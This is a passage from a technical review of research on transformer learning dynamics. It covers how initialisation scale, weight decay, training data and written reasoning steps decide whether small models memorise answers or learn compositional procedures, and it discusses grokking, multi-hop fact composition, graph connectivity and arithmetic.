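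A model that fills in the held-out column has composed two functions it knows, which meets the operational definition of reasoning.

### How the size of the starting weights changes the answer

Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Initialization is Critical to Whether Transformers Fit Composite Functions*, designed a version of the task in which a model's answer reveals its method. The keys are numbers, and the four anchors add 5, add 1, subtract 2 and subtract 8. Of the 16 ordered pairs, 14 follow the rule in training. For "subtract 2, then subtract 8", they changed the result from subtracting 10 to subtracting 6. They left the reverse pair, "subtract 8, then subtract 2", out of training. When tested on this omitted pair with a key of 50, a model that applies the two functions in turn outputs 40, while a model that copies the altered pair outputs 44.

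Models with small starting weights composed the functions, and models with larger ones copied the altered pair. With still larger weights, deep models did badly even on training pairs. GPT-2-style transformers followed the same trend. For each random seed, however, the researchers tried nine learning rates and kept the highest score for each of the two answers. The results therefore show what each initialisation scale can produce, which may differ from what it usually produces.

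The two kinds of model also processed the prompt differently. In a two-layer model that copied, the first layer merged the two anchors into one item and the second layer added the key. In a model that composed, the first layer brought the key to each anchor separately and the second layer combined the results. Zhang, Lin and colleagues describe the difference in terms of how much each model has to learn. Composing requires learning four functions, while treating each pair and its reverse as the same requires ten. With very large starting weights, the model learns each case individually.

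A follow-up by Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2025), *Complexity Control Facilitates Reasoning-Based Compositional Generalization in Transformers*, held out both orders of this pair and varied weight decay as well. The starting weights came from a normal distribution with standard deviation 1/d^γ, where d is the number of inputs to the layer. A higher γ therefore means smaller weights, and many standard methods use 0.5. With weight decay fixed at 0.01, three values of γ illustrate the outcomes:

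| γ | Standard deviation for a layer with 64 inputs | New cases of familiar pairs | Held-out pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.44 | Poor | Poor |
| 0.5 | 0.13 | Good | Poor |
| 0.8 | 0.04 | Good | Good |

Stronger weight decay pushed models in the same direction as smaller starting weights. As the middle row shows, a model can do well on new cases of familiar pairs without having learned the separate functions, so ordinary tests can be misleading.

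To check whether the successful models worked in steps, the researchers blocked information about the second anchor and compared the remaining vectors. Adding 1 to 34 and subtracting 2 from 37, for example, both give 35, so a model that calculates the intermediate result should produce similar vectors for the two prompts. Models that composed did produce similar vectors for such prompts, while the vectors in models that succeeded only on familiar pairs had little in common.

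### Condensation

Zhang, Lin and colleagues attribute the effect to complexity. One can picture a neuron's input weights as an arrow. In models that composed, the arrows within a layer clustered around a few directions, a pattern known as condensation. A condensed layer behaves like a much smaller one because many of its neurons respond to the same thing.

They measured this with the stable rank, which is the sum of a matrix's squared singular values divided by the square of the largest. Two neurons with weights (1, 0) and (0, 1) have a stable rank of 2, which falls to 1 if both have weights (1, 0). The stable rank of the first layer's query matrix was highest in models that memorised and lowest in models that composed. The composing models' embeddings also placed the numbers in a regular order, with steps of 3 and 4 along two directions. These steps match the differences between the anchors'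 functions.

Condensation could be a by-product of composing rather than its cause, but the complexity account also made a testable prediction. If models with small starting weights tend towards the simplest fit, exceptions to the rule should slow them down. The researchers tested this by changing more and more pairs to break the rule. Models with small starting weights took longer to fit the data as the exceptions increased, while models with larger ones took about the same time regardless.

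Several more realistic tests gave similar results. In one, models learned to add numbers from 0 to 999, but training left out every sum in which both numbers lay between 400 and 600. Small starting weights or strong weight decay generally led to correct answers in this gap, while the opposite settings did not produce perfect accuracy. On COGS, a test of sentence interpretation, two sets of models both exceeded 99% on familiar kinds of sentence but differed clearly on new combinations. The two sets differed in both starting weights and weight decay, so the comparison does not separate their effects. GPT-2 Medium models trained on 40 billion tokens of code, or of code and Wikipedia, also predicted text better with smaller starting weights.

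Zhang, Lin and colleagues warn that pushing a model towards reasoning can weaken its memory for specific information. They suggest compensating with an external retrieval system, so that the model does the reasoning and a database supplies the facts.

### Why small starting weights favour some tasks

Yao, Zhang and Xu (2025), in *An Analysis for Reasoning Bias of Language Models with Small Initialization*, traced the effect to the first stage of training. They trained a two-layer transformer on two tasks at once. In the reasoning task, each of ten "reasoning" anchors meant adding a different number, from 11 to 20, to the key. In the memory task, each combination of a key and two of ten "memory" anchors had a randomly chosen answer. With γ = 0.3, the training loss fell at nearly the same rate on both tasks, but the loss on held-out pairs of reasoning anchors hardly changed. With γ = 0.8, the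 model learned the reasoning task, including the held-out pairs, much sooner than the memory task.

The explanation lies in the gradient for the embeddings. In a simplified model without attention, if the starting weights are very small, the embedding e_s of token s changes at first according to

$$\frac{de_s}{dt}=r_s\left(P_s-\frac{1}{V}\mathbf 1\right)W_2^{\top}W_1^{\top}.$$

Here r_s is how often token s appears, V is the vocabulary size, **1** is a vector of ones, and W₁ and W₂ are the weights of the two layers after the embeddings. P_s lists how often each answer occurs in examples containing s. The update depends on the right answers minus the average of all answers, as it does when gradient descent stores a single fact.

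Every memory anchor has the same P_s, because its answers are spread evenly over all the keys. The memory anchors' embeddings therefore receive almost the same updates, and the model cannot tell the anchors apart. For the reasoning anchors, P_s shifts with the number the anchor adds. The average answer is about 97 for examples containing anchor 11 and about 106 for those containing anchor 20. The reasoning anchors' embeddings soon separate, with similar numbers staying close together.

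Yao and colleagues found a similar difference in a GPT-2 model trained on a mixture of PrOntoQA, a set of logic questions with worked solutions, and TinyStories, a set of simple children's stories. The loss fell faster on PrOntoQA. Early in training, the average cosine similarity between token embeddings was 0.123 for PrOntoQA and 0.531 for TinyStories. The two datasets differ in many other ways, so this comparison is only suggestive.

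One of their own experiments suggests that "reasoning bias" is too broad a name. They built a second memory task in which the answers were still random but came from a range that depended on the key and anchors. The model learned it much faster than the ordinary memory task, although neither task had a rule to discover. At least at first, small starting weights favour tokens with distinctive sets of answers. Tokens that take part in a rule often, but not always, have this property.

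### When weight decay makes a difference

These experiments kept weight decay constant throughout training, whereas Ali (2026), in *Critical Windows of Complexity Control*, applied it for only part of the time. The task had 16 keys and eight anchors, each a random permutation of the keys. Training covered 45 of the 64 ordered pairs of anchors, giving 720 examples, and the other 19 pairs gave 304 test cases. The model was a two-layer transformer with 64-dimensional embeddings, trained for 20,000 steps. Each window of decay lasted a quarter of training and was four times as strong as the decay in the constant run, so the total amount was the same.

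| Steps with weight decay | Accuracy on held-out pairs |
|---|---|
| None | 0.15 |
| 0 to 5,000 | 0.15 |
| 100 to 5,100 | 0.61 |
| 400 to 5,400 | 0.93 |
| 5,000 to 10,000 | 0.93 |
| 15,000 to 20,000 | 0.74 |
| 0 to 20,000 | 0.91 |

Ali treats 0.15 as chance level, though a random guess among 16 keys would be right only 6% of the time. The figures are averages over three or four runs, and the result for the window starting at step 100 varied widely between runs. Even so, the effect of timing is large. When Ali applied the same total decay within 2,000 steps, accuracy was 0.10 if those steps came early in training, 0.85 if they came in the middle and 0.50 if they came at the end.

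Ali explains the timing with a simplified model that has one path for memorising and another for reasoning:

$$f(k,a,b)=M_{ab}\,e_k+\left(u_b^{\top}W_2u_a\right)W_1e_k.$$

Here e_k is the embedding of the key, and u_a and u_b are the embeddings of the anchors. The first term has a separate matrix M_ab for every pair of anchors, like the separate tables in the tiny example. The second uses the same two matrices, W₁ and W₂, for all pairs.

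The two paths learn at different speeds. The gradient for M_ab does not depend on the size of any other weight, so memorising starts at full speed. In the second path, W₁ and W₂ multiply each other, so learning starts slowly, as it does in linear attention. If the starting weights have standard deviation γ/√d, the second path learns at a rate proportional to γ². With Ali's settings, where γ = 0.8 and d = 64, memorising is about 100 times as fast as the second path.

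This leaves a period in which the model has memorised the training pairs but the shared path is still growing. Because the memorised answers are already right, the loss gradient on the tables is small, and weight decay can shrink them. The shared path then grows to correct the resulting errors. According to the theory, decay that ends before this period shrinks both paths in proportion and does not affect the outcome, while decay that begins after it comes too late.

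The theory explains less of the data than it may seem to. Its result about early decay covers windows that end by about step 500, but the early window that failed ran to step 5,000. That window also shared 4,900 of its 5,000 steps with the one that reached 0.61. If decay in the first few hundred steps did nothing, the two should have performed alike. The run with constant decay also started at step 0, and it succeeded. The last window reached 0.74, although the theory predicts that it should fail.

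The amount of decay is also hard to explain. Under the paper's printed update rule, decay in the window shrinks the weights by about 0.1% in 100 steps and 6% in 5,000. Either the outcome depends on such a small change in the weights, or the experiments used stronger decay than the rule describes. A more basic flaw is that the simplified model cannot compose different functions, which the task requires. Its "reasoning" path multiplies one shared matrix by a number, so every pair of anchors gets the same function apart from scale.

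The experimental pattern also held under some changes to the setup. With ordinary gradient descent with momentum instead of AdamW, a window of weight decay in the middle of training reached 0.99 and an early one 0.32. With four layers, middle windows gave about 0.5, against 0.10 for an early window and 0.15 for constant decay. But constant decay in the original two-layer setup gave 0.91 in one experiment and 0.77 in another, so small differences between schedules mean little.

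### Is smaller always better?

Zhang, Lin and colleagues found that smaller starting weights favoured reasoning, as did Yao and colleagues, but Ali found the opposite trend. Ali did 12 runs at each setting with a well-placed window of weight decay. With γ = 1.1, all 12 runs scored above 0.5 on the held-out pairs, and their average was 0.97. With γ = 0.5, which means smaller weights under Ali's definition, only eight did, and the average was 0.64. Some runs with small weights still reached 0.99, so training could still reach the general solution, but less reliably.

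The findings disagree less than their opposite trends suggest. For a layer with 64 inputs, Ali's range from 0.5 to 1.1 corresponds to standard deviations between 0.06 and 0.14, on either side of the common default of 0.125. The setting of 0.8 that worked well for Zhang, Lin and colleagues would give 0.04, smaller than anything in Ali's 12-run comparison. Ali also fixed the length of training, and small weights may need more training.

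It may matter more that Ali's anchors rearrange the keys at random, so each anchor leads to every answer equally often across all the keys. All the anchors then have the same P_s in Yao and colleagues' formula, as Yao and colleagues' own memory anchors do. Small weights would not give Ali's anchors the head start that they give to anchors that add different numbers, even though Ali's task has a rule to learn. This explanation would reconcile the two sets of results, but nobody has tested it directly.

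Ali also found that a model can be too simple. A fifth of the way through training, Ali used a related measure to estimate how many independent patterns the value matrices contained. Without weight decay, this number averaged 42 and accuracy on held-out pairs was 0.14. At the best setting the figures were 33 and 0.93, and with very strong decay they were 22 and 0.11. The best models were therefore condensed to an intermediate degree, whereas Zhang, Lin and colleagues reported only that composing went with lower complexity.

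The critical window did not appear in Ali's two other tests. On addition with remainders, the model solved unseen sums after about 700 steps with constant decay, and after about 3,500 when decay was limited to part of training. On SCAN, which turns commands such as "jump twice" into actions, the model was trained on "jump" alone and on other verbs in combinations. It never produced a fully correct sequence for the unseen combinations with "jump" under any decay schedule. Zhang, Lin and colleagues improved results on a different SCAN test, with "turn left" as the held-out command. Ali concludes that timing matters only when training can reach both a memorising and a general solution. So far the clear evidence for a critical window comes from one artificial task and very small models.

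### Grokking: from a table to a calculation

A single model sometimes moves from memorising to a general solution during training. Alethea Power and colleagues reported in 2022 that networks trained on small algorithmic problems could fit all their training examples while failing on held-out ones, then learn to solve those after much more training. This delayed improvement is called grokking. Weight decay was essential in those experiments, according to *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026).

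The best-understood case is modular addition, which adds two numbers and keeps only the remainder after dividing by a fixed number p. On a clock, for example, p = 12 and 9 + 5 = 2. Ali's version used p = 67, which gives 4,489 possible sums. Training included 40% of them, so a table of the training sums has no entries for the other 60%.

Neel Nanda and colleagues showed in 2023 how a transformer that has grokked can calculate the missing answers. As *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) explains, the network places the numbers on a circle and turns addition into rotation. On a clock, 9 is at 270 degrees and 5 is at 150 degrees. Their sum is 420 degrees, which is the same position as 60 degrees, or 2. A network can combine the two angles by multiplying and adding their sines and cosines:

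$$\cos(\theta_a+\theta_b)=\cos\theta_a\cos\theta_b-\sin\theta_a\sin\theta_b.$$

The network can then score each possible answer c by the cosine of θ_a + θ_b − θ_c, which is largest when c is right. On a single circle, the neighbouring answers score almost as well. On the clock, for example, the right answer scores 1 and the next hour scores 0.87. A second circle, on which each hour moves five times as far, helps separate them. The two scores add up to 2 for the right answer, 0 for its neighbours and at most 1 for any other answer.

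The circles are a kind of geometric memory, but the network calculates with the positions on them rather than just looking for the closest match. Grokking is also hard to describe as a change in a database's records, because the network gets the training sums right both before and after it, but afterwards produces the answers in a completely different way.

The usual explanation for the switch is efficiency. *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking* (2026) summarises a 2023 argument by Varma and colleagues that, with weights of the same total size, the general circuit gives right answers higher scores than the memorising one. Weight decay therefore favours the general circuit in the long run, even though memorising comes first. *The Geometry of Grokking* (2025) isolated the later stage in a simulation that allowed only weight changes that kept the training loss at exactly zero. The circular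 arrangement still formed, and after about 1,000 steps the network answered unseen sums correctly. Since there was no training error left to reduce, the pressure towards smaller weights must have produced the change.

*Probability-Signature Dynamics* argues that weight decay acts as a threshold that determines whether the circular structure forms. Other ways of constraining the network may have the same effect. *Dissecting Geometric Constraints in Grokking* (2026), which reports 960 training runs, examines a design that removes weight decay, fixes the length of internal vectors and changes how the network scores answers. Such designs shorten the delay before generalisation. The full version also starts with wave-like embeddings, which give the network part of the solution, so the paper tests the other components without them.

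### Composing facts and comparing them

Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024), in *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners*, looked for grokking in tasks closer to factual knowledge. In their composition task, a model had to combine two stored facts, such as a person's city and that city's country, without writing down the intermediate step. The data were an artificial network of 2,000 entities with 20 facts each. Training included all 40,000 facts and many combinations of them, but 5% of the facts never appeared in a combination.

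An eight-layer transformer fitted its training data after about 14,000 steps. Up to that point, its accuracy never exceeded 9.2% on new combinations of facts that had appeared in other combinations during training. After about 50 times as much training, that accuracy was almost perfect. On combinations of facts that had appeared only individually, accuracy stayed at zero even after two million steps.

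Wang and colleagues traced the calculation by replacing internal vectors with those from a slightly different prompt and checking whether the answer changed. In the finished model, the lower layers look up the first fact to get the intermediate entity, such as the city, and the upper layers then look up the second fact. The link from the intermediate entity to the answer was very weak when the model had just fitted the training data, and it grew much stronger during grokking.

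Efficiency can explain this switch too. A model that memorised everything would need to store the 40,000 individual facts and the roughly 274,000 combined facts in the training set, or about 314,000 items. The two-step circuit stores at most 80,000, with the 40,000 individual facts in its lower layers and up to 40,000 copies in its upper layers. Consistent with this, stronger weight decay made grokking faster.

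The second set of copies also explains the failure. A transformer's upper layers cannot use facts stored only in its lower layers, and copying a fact into the upper layers lowers the training loss only if some training example uses it in the second step. The model has learned how to combine facts, but it fails when the upper layers lack the fact needed for the second step, which would not happen if both steps used a single store, as in a database.

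In the comparison task, the model learned attributes of 1,000 entities, such as their ages, and had to determine which of two entities ranked higher. It could look up both values at once in the lower layers and compare them in the upper ones, so it did not need a second store of facts. After grokking, it succeeded even for entities whose attributes had never appeared in a training comparison.

Wang and colleagues made the comparison task harder by removing some entities' attribute values from the training data, so the model had to infer how those entities ranked from comparisons with others. The grokked transformer was right 99.3% of the time and had inferred most of the missing values. GPT-4-Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Pro, which received the facts in their prompts, scored at most 37.3%, where random guessing would score 33.3%. Those models are long out of date, and the small transformer had trained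 extensively on this one task. The result is therefore better evidence that training can combine facts in the weights into new ones than of the limits of large models.

*Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) located the difficulty with composition more exactly by testing the two steps separately. The model eventually handled combinations whose first fact had appeared only on its own in training, but it failed when the second fact had appeared only on its own. When the model answers a question about a single fact, its lower layers already find the answer and its upper layers only pass it on, so training on single facts never teaches the upper layers to do a lookup. Running the same four layers twice, so that both steps used the same weights, substantially raised accuracy on the failed combinations. Wang and colleagues had also found that sharing weights between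 layers helped.

*Is Grokking Worthwhile?* (2026), which studied transformers with shared layers, reports that a model can grok without using the general circuit and can acquire the circuit without grokking. It also found that models followed the same reasoning path on familiar data before and after grokking. On this view, grokking connects memorised facts to an existing structure, so describing it as replacing memorised answers with a calculation is more accurate for modular addition than for factual composition.

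Changing the training data can also solve the problem. *Unveiling the Mechanisms of Multi-Hop Reasoning in Transformers via Identity Bridge* (2025) added examples that map each intermediate entity to itself. Venuto and Venuto (2026), in *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers*, tried this in a more complex setting, without any combined facts in the training data, and it did not work. They succeeded by instead showing each individual fact a second time, in the position that the second fact occupies in a combined question. An ordinary eight-layer transformer then composed all the held-out facts in a network of 200 entities, although it had never seen any of them in a combination.

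## Which training examples produce an algorithm and which a shortcut

Which examples a transformer trains on can determine whether it learns an algorithm or a shortcut that fails on unfamiliar cases, even when every example has the right answer. The clearest demonstration uses graph connectivity, the problem of finding which points in a network can reach one another.

### Two ways to judge whether nodes are connected

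Ye, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity*, trained two-layer transformers on random graphs of 20 nodes, where each possible link had an 8% chance of being present. Given all the links, the model had to decide whether a path joined each pair of nodes. It solved almost all new graphs of this kind without error. But it failed on nearly every graph made of two separate chains of ten nodes, and on nearly every one made of two separate cliques, which are groups whose members all link to one another. Neither a wide search over training settings nor extra layers fixed this.

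The exact method uses powers of the adjacency matrix A, which here also links each node to itself. Entry (i, j) of A^k counts the k-step routes between nodes i and j. Because of the self-links, it is positive exactly when the nodes are at most k links apart. The shortcut multiplies the two nodes' degrees, the number of links each has. This gives a good guess at whether they are connected, because two nodes with many links in a typical random graph usually belong to the same large cluster.

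The two methods disagree on a graph made up of two triangles, 1–2–3 and 4–5–6, and a chain, a–b–c–d, with no links between the three. If each node's link to itself counts, the triangle nodes have degree 3 and the ends of the chain have degree 2.

| Pair | Connected? | Product of degrees | Entry in A³ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | Yes | 9 | 9 |
| 1 and 4 | No | 9 | 0 |
| a and d | Yes | 4 | 1 |

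The shortcut scores the unconnected pair higher than the ends of the chain, so no cut-off classifies both correctly. The entries in A³ are positive only for the connected pairs.

### The limit set by depth

To find out what transformers can compute on this task, Ye and colleagues analysed a simplified version. Each layer appends its result to the existing vectors instead of adding it to them, and attention replaces softmax with a function that sets negative scores to zero. The input is h₀ = [I, A], the identity matrix placed next to A. If the first layer's weight matrix is also the identity, its attention computes

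$$\frac1n\,(h_0h_0^{\top})h_0=\frac1n\,[\,I+A^2,\;A+A^3\,],$$

where n is the number of nodes. One layer therefore gets from A to A³, a second gets to A⁹, and a third to A²⁷.

With L layers, the model can solve every graph whose diameter, the largest distance between any two connected nodes, is at most 3^L. Every L-layer model of this kind with nonnegative weights provably gets some graph of diameter 3^L + 1 wrong. In experiments that also allowed negative weights, models with two and three layers were at least 99% accurate on pairs of nodes up to 9 and 27 links apart, respectively, and unreliable beyond that.

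A chain of ten nodes has a diameter of 9, so two layers are enough for it. The original models must have failed because of what they learned.

### Why large graphs favour the shortcut

If a model treats all nodes alike, each of its weight matrices splits into two parts. The local part combines information between nodes that share neighbours and produces powers of A. The global part spreads totals across the whole graph and produces products of degrees.

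Suppose the global part grows slightly, which raises the score of nodes i and j by D_ij. The loss then changes in proportion to the average, over the training graphs, of

$$\sum_{\text{unconnected pairs}}D_{ij}\;-\sum_{\text{connected pairs}}\frac{1-p_{ij}}{p_{ij}}\,D_{ij},$$

where p_ij is the probability that the model currently gives to a connection. When this quantity is negative, gradient descent strengthens the global part.

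Early in training, a connected pair might have a p of 0.01, which gives it a weight of 99 in the second sum, and both parts of the matrix grow. Once the local part has raised p to 0.99, the pair's weight falls to 0.01, while each unconnected pair keeps its full weight. The total then becomes positive, and training shrinks the shortcut.

Connected pairs more than 3^L links apart behave differently. The local part gives them a score of zero no matter how long training lasts, so their weights stay high and only the global part can lower their loss. If the training data contain enough of these pairs, the shortcut keeps growing.

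The formal theorem is weaker than this account suggests, because it proves only that the global part disappears if the penalty from unconnected pairs outweighs the reward from connected ones. Ye and colleagues found by experiment how many large graphs it takes to change which is larger.

In a one-layer model trained only on graphs within its limit, the local part made up almost all of the weights. The same restriction worked for ordinary two-layer transformers, which could solve the separate chains and cliques after training on graphs with a diameter of at most 9. The training data could also include a few graphs over the limit. The models still solved the test chains perfectly as long as the local part made up more than roughly 90% of the weights, measured by their squared size.

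A one-layer model, whose limit is a diameter of 3, did best when trained on graphs with diameters up to 3. It solved only the shorter test chains after training on diameters up to 2, and it struggled with both short and longer chains when training included diameters up to 4.

Adding correctly labelled large graphs to the training data made the transformer worse at smaller graphs it could otherwise solve, which contradicts the prediction that records in a model are independent. Even the successful models learned a procedure with a fixed range, so they would fail on much larger graphs.

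### Why hard problems need easier ones

A similar limit applies to chained lookups, such as "a = 3. b = a. c = b. c = ?". *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (Muşat, 2024) showed under simplifying assumptions that each layer can at most triple the number of tokens whose information has reached the end of the prompt. A chain of D lookups therefore needs at least log₃(2D) layers, or three for five lookups and four for 14.

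Muşat trained 64 transformers, with between one and eight layers, to output only the last token of a chain of three lookups. All of them failed, even those with enough layers for the task. Another 64 were trained to output every token along the chain, and with enough layers they learned chains of five. Each of these runs learned the lookups in order. In a separate 24-layer model, an induction head formed after about 450 passes through the data, and later heads reused it to reach the next tokens one at a time.

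Muşat calls the intermediate tokens an implicit curriculum and suggests that ordinary text provides something similar, since it contains tasks of varying difficulty. The experiment is only indirect evidence for this claim about ordinary text, because it gave the models the intermediate answers to hard problems rather than a mixture of easy and hard problems.

*Learning Compositional Functions with Transformers from Easy-to-Hard Data* (Wang, Nichani and colleagues, 2025) studies such a mixture. In its task, the model has to alternate between facts in the prompt and facts in its weights. For example, a prompt might say that John plays quarterback and that the football game is on Sunday. To work out when John plays, the model also has to know that a quarterback plays football.

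Learning from k-step problems alone provably takes an amount of data or computation that grows exponentially with k, for a broad class of learning methods that serves as a model of gradient descent. If training also includes problems of 1, 2, 4 and so on up to k steps, the amount needed grows only polynomially, whether the easy problems come first or all of them are mixed together. The shorter problems help because each layer can join two chains that earlier layers have worked out. A model faces the same difficulty on path-star graphs when it has to learn the first step without help.

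In practice, easier examples may not remove all of the need for extra training data. Yao, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning*, trained GPT-2-style models on problems with two, three and four steps, without letting them write the steps out. The data the models needed grew exponentially with the number of steps. A curriculum reduced this requirement but did not eliminate it.

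### Guessing first, then composing

In *How Do LLMs Perform Two-Hop Reasoning in Context?*, Guo, Zhu and colleagues (2025) followed a three-layer transformer as it learned to combine two facts from its prompt. Each prompt contained five separate chains of two facts, such as "A is the father of B" and "B is the father of C", written as bare symbols. The prompt ended with the first symbol of one chain, and the model had to give the last symbol of that chain.

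For about the first 400 training steps, the model learned to choose evenly among the five possible ends, without using the question. It gave items a positive score for coming second in a link and a negative score for coming first. The middle item of each chain appears once in each position, so its scores cancelled out and only the ends had a positive total. This shortcut reduces the loss from 3.40, for guessing among all 30 symbols in the vocabulary, to 1.61.

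Around step 800, accuracy rose sharply to almost 100%. The model now used its second layer to find the middle item and its third to find the end. Its method needed one layer for each lookup, plus one to link neighbouring tokens, which fits Yao and colleagues' finding that the number of layers required grew in proportion to the number of steps. However, theorists had designed a method that needs fewer layers for long chains.

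To test what caused the sudden change, the researchers simulated the final mechanism without the guessing, using only three adjustable numbers, one for each layer. The loss stayed flat for about 1,000 steps and then dropped abruptly. The final mechanism can therefore produce a sharp transition by itself, because each part helps little until the others work.

Llama-2-7B, a language model that Meta released in 2023, showed signs of the same guessing. One irrelevant chain in the prompt halved the probability of the right answer. After fine-tuning on 1,000 prompts with one irrelevant chain each, the model usually chose correctly even when a prompt contained four, so it had learned more than how to pick between two options. The experiment measured only the model's answers, so it does not establish that the large model uses the same mechanism as the small one.

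### How data statistics decide between copying and memorising

*Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks* (Musat, Pimentel and colleagues, 2026) presents a theory that predicts how statistics of the training data affect competing circuits. The theory is based on an invariant manifold, a set of weight settings that training never leaves once it starts there. For a two-layer attention model with one head per layer, the manifold has only 28 dimensions, each describing a simple operation such as attending to the previous position.

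In the main experiment, the model had to complete pairs of tokens, and nearly all the learning took place along four of the 28 dimensions. Three form an induction head, which copies the partner from the prompt. The fourth stores each common token's usual partner in the weights. After "Alan", the stored association might predict "Turing", while the induction head would predict "Baker" if the prompt had already mentioned Alan Baker.

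The stored association formed first. Once it is in place, the induction head's gradient shrinks to a fraction

$$f_r+(1-f_r)f_v$$

of its original size. Here f_r is the share of questions about rare tokens, which the model cannot memorise, and f_v is how often a common token has an unusual partner. The formula adds up the cases that memorising gets wrong. In all other cases the answer is already right, so there is almost no error left from which the induction head could learn.

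If rare tokens and unusual partners each occur 1% of the time, the gradient falls to about 2% of its original strength, and the induction head forms much later. If each occurs 10% of the time, 19% remains. If rare tokens occur 10% of the time and unusual partners half the time, 55% remains. Repetition also strengthens the gradient, which is about b times as large when the relevant pair appears b times in a prompt that contains many other pairs.

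These formulas hold exactly only in limiting cases, such as a very large vocabulary. The theory also assumes orthogonal embeddings and fixed value matrices. Musat and colleagues proved that a model that starts on the manifold stays on it during training. They did not prove that a model starting elsewhere will move onto it, although their models did move towards it. When they confined training to the four important dimensions, learning followed nearly the same course as before.

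Two training runs on the same data can produce the same ability in different layers, because the result also depends on the starting weights. A three-layer model can build an induction head from any two of its layers, and small changes in two of the starting weights could switch which version formed. A large starting weight in one version sometimes helped another form by holding back the third.

*From Shortcut to Induction Head* (2025) reports that, in a one-layer model, the diversity of the training data determines whether gradient descent produces an induction head or a shortcut based on token positions.

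### Why written steps help

Written steps let even a one-layer model chain two stored facts, and they also make long problems easier to learn. Each step has its own training signal, and the model can read the previous result from the text instead of computing it within a limited number of layers.

*Are Transformers Able to Reason by Connecting Separated Knowledge in Training Data?* (Yin and Wang, 2025) tested whether written steps let a model join facts it had only seen separately. In the task, letters stand for quantities with fixed relations, such as B = A + 1 and C = B + 2. The training data contained fragments of these chains, mixed with unrelated letters and random values. At test time, the model had to write a complete chain that had never appeared in training.

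Without an example in the prompt, the models almost never produced the right sequence of letters. They did calculate the right values when the researchers supplied the earlier steps. One worked example with different numbers was usually enough to raise accuracy sharply, provided the training fragments were at least about 0.3 times as long as the full chain. With fragments of up to three letters and chains of about five, the results depended on the size of the model:

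| Layers | Heads per layer | Complete chains correct |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2% |
| 1 | 2 | 78% |
| 2 | 1 | 77% |
| 2 | 2 | 100% |

The worked example shows which letters to write and in what order, and induction heads copy that order, so the model does not have to select which facts to connect. It still applies relations stored in its weights in combinations that did not appear in training, which meets the operational definition of reasoning.

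*Transformers Provably Learn Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Length Generalization* (Huang, Wen and colleagues, 2025) proves that gradient descent can teach a one-layer transformer to track a value through a series of instructions by writing down the result of each step. For example, if the value is a position on a six-hour clock, starting at 2, and the instructions are to add 3 and then add 5, the model writes 5, then 4. At each step, attention has to find the latest result and the next instruction, and the feed-forward layer combines them.

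How far this carries over to longer problems depends on the type of instruction. On the clock, only one instruction leads from any given position to any other. Attention then becomes sharply focused, and a model trained on short problems can solve much longer ones. If the instructions rearrange five objects and the model tracks one of them, many rearrangements have the same effect on that object. This spreads attention more widely, so the model can only solve problems up to a constant factor longer than those it was trained on.

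Training the model on its own solutions removes this limit. Huang and colleagues proved that a model trained on its solutions to problems of one length can solve problems twice as long, and those new solutions become the next round of training data. In their experiment, the model began with correct solutions of length 5, then trained on its own solutions of length 10, 20 and 40. By the end it did about as well as the clock model on long problems of up to 160 steps. The method depends on the model solving problems correctly at each new length, because nobody corrects its solutions.

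The problem with five objects also shows how writing out steps extends what a transformer can do. If a widely believed conjecture in complexity theory is true, no transformer with a fixed number of layers can solve this problem at every length when it has to answer immediately. But even a one-layer model can learn to solve it by writing out the steps.

The training data need not contain the steps. *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (2026) proves that reinforcement learning that rewards only the final answer can teach a simplified transformer to follow a chain link by link, and to solve longer chains than those in training, if enough of the training problems are simple. Without simple problems, the model's behaviour hardly changes even after exponentially long training.

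### Addition in an unexpected order

The strongest evidence against the view that transformers learn ordinary step-by-step procedures comes from arithmetic. In *Shattered Compositionality*, Zhao, Uppaal and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers to add four numbers between 0 and 999. People usually start with the units and carry to the left, but the models learned the thousands digit first and the units last. Writing the answers backwards, so that the units came first, did not change this order and made learning slower.

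Zhao and colleagues explain the order by the correlations in the data. In 349 + 102 + 382 + 907 = 1740, the hundreds digits add up to 16. The remaining digits can add at most three more hundreds, so the thousands digit must be 1. Even a single large hundreds digit makes a large thousands digit more likely. A single units digit gives no information about the last digit of the answer, because the other three numbers can make that digit anything. It is informative only when combined with information about the carry, which the model can learn while learning the higher digits.

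They tested this account by replacing the thousands digit in the training answers with a random one. The models then failed to learn the lower digits, even after hundreds of thousands of steps. They also failed when the answers were correct but written backwards, and the researchers ignored errors in the thousands digit during training. In that format the thousands digit comes last, so the models cannot be reading it to work out the others. Learning to predict it probably builds an internal estimate that the models need to work out the other digits, although the researchers did not look inside the models to check.

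Larger models with 20 million and 100 million parameters learned in the same order, as did a pretrained Pythia model with 1 billion parameters. Training on worked solutions that grouped the digits by place changed the order, but it still did not match the human one.

Learning several skills at once can also cause errors. When the models learned to sort numbers, they sometimes mixed digits from different inputs, for example by turning 6589 and 6682 into 6582 and 6689. These errors were more common when digit comparisons at two positions gave opposite results (6.6%) than when they agreed (3.6%). Zhao and colleagues use the term "shattered compositionality" for skills that develop in reverse or in parallel, especially when they interfere with one another.

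These results do not support the retrieval view, at least if retrieval means looking up exact problems seen in training. There are a trillion possible addition problems of this kind, and the training set contained a million, so almost every test problem was new. A model that solves them has to calculate, even if it learns to do so in an unfamiliar order. But the study undermines the assumption that a model that answers correctly has learned the textbook method and will be reliable wherever that method is.

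Zhao and colleagues looked for similar weaknesses in ten openly available language models. To each of 50 problems based on GSM8K, they added one to six clauses, each adding another number to the final sum. Every model became less accurate as the problems grew longer, often because it left out a number or counted one twice. Zhao and colleagues compare these errors to the mixed-up numbers in the sorting task, but having to track more items in a longer prompt could cause the same errors without any conflict between skills.

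## How far the toy-model results carry over to large language models

The controlled experiments leave out much of what makes current language models work. Most trained transformers with a few layers, or a single layer of linear attention, on data generated from simple rules. The networks usually had to answer in a single forward pass, one run through the layers without writing out intermediate steps. Large models have dozens of layers and train on ordinary text about almost everything. Their developers then train them further with reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers, and many models write long chains of reasoning before they reply. The proofs about written steps and reinforcement learning cover only simplified transformers.

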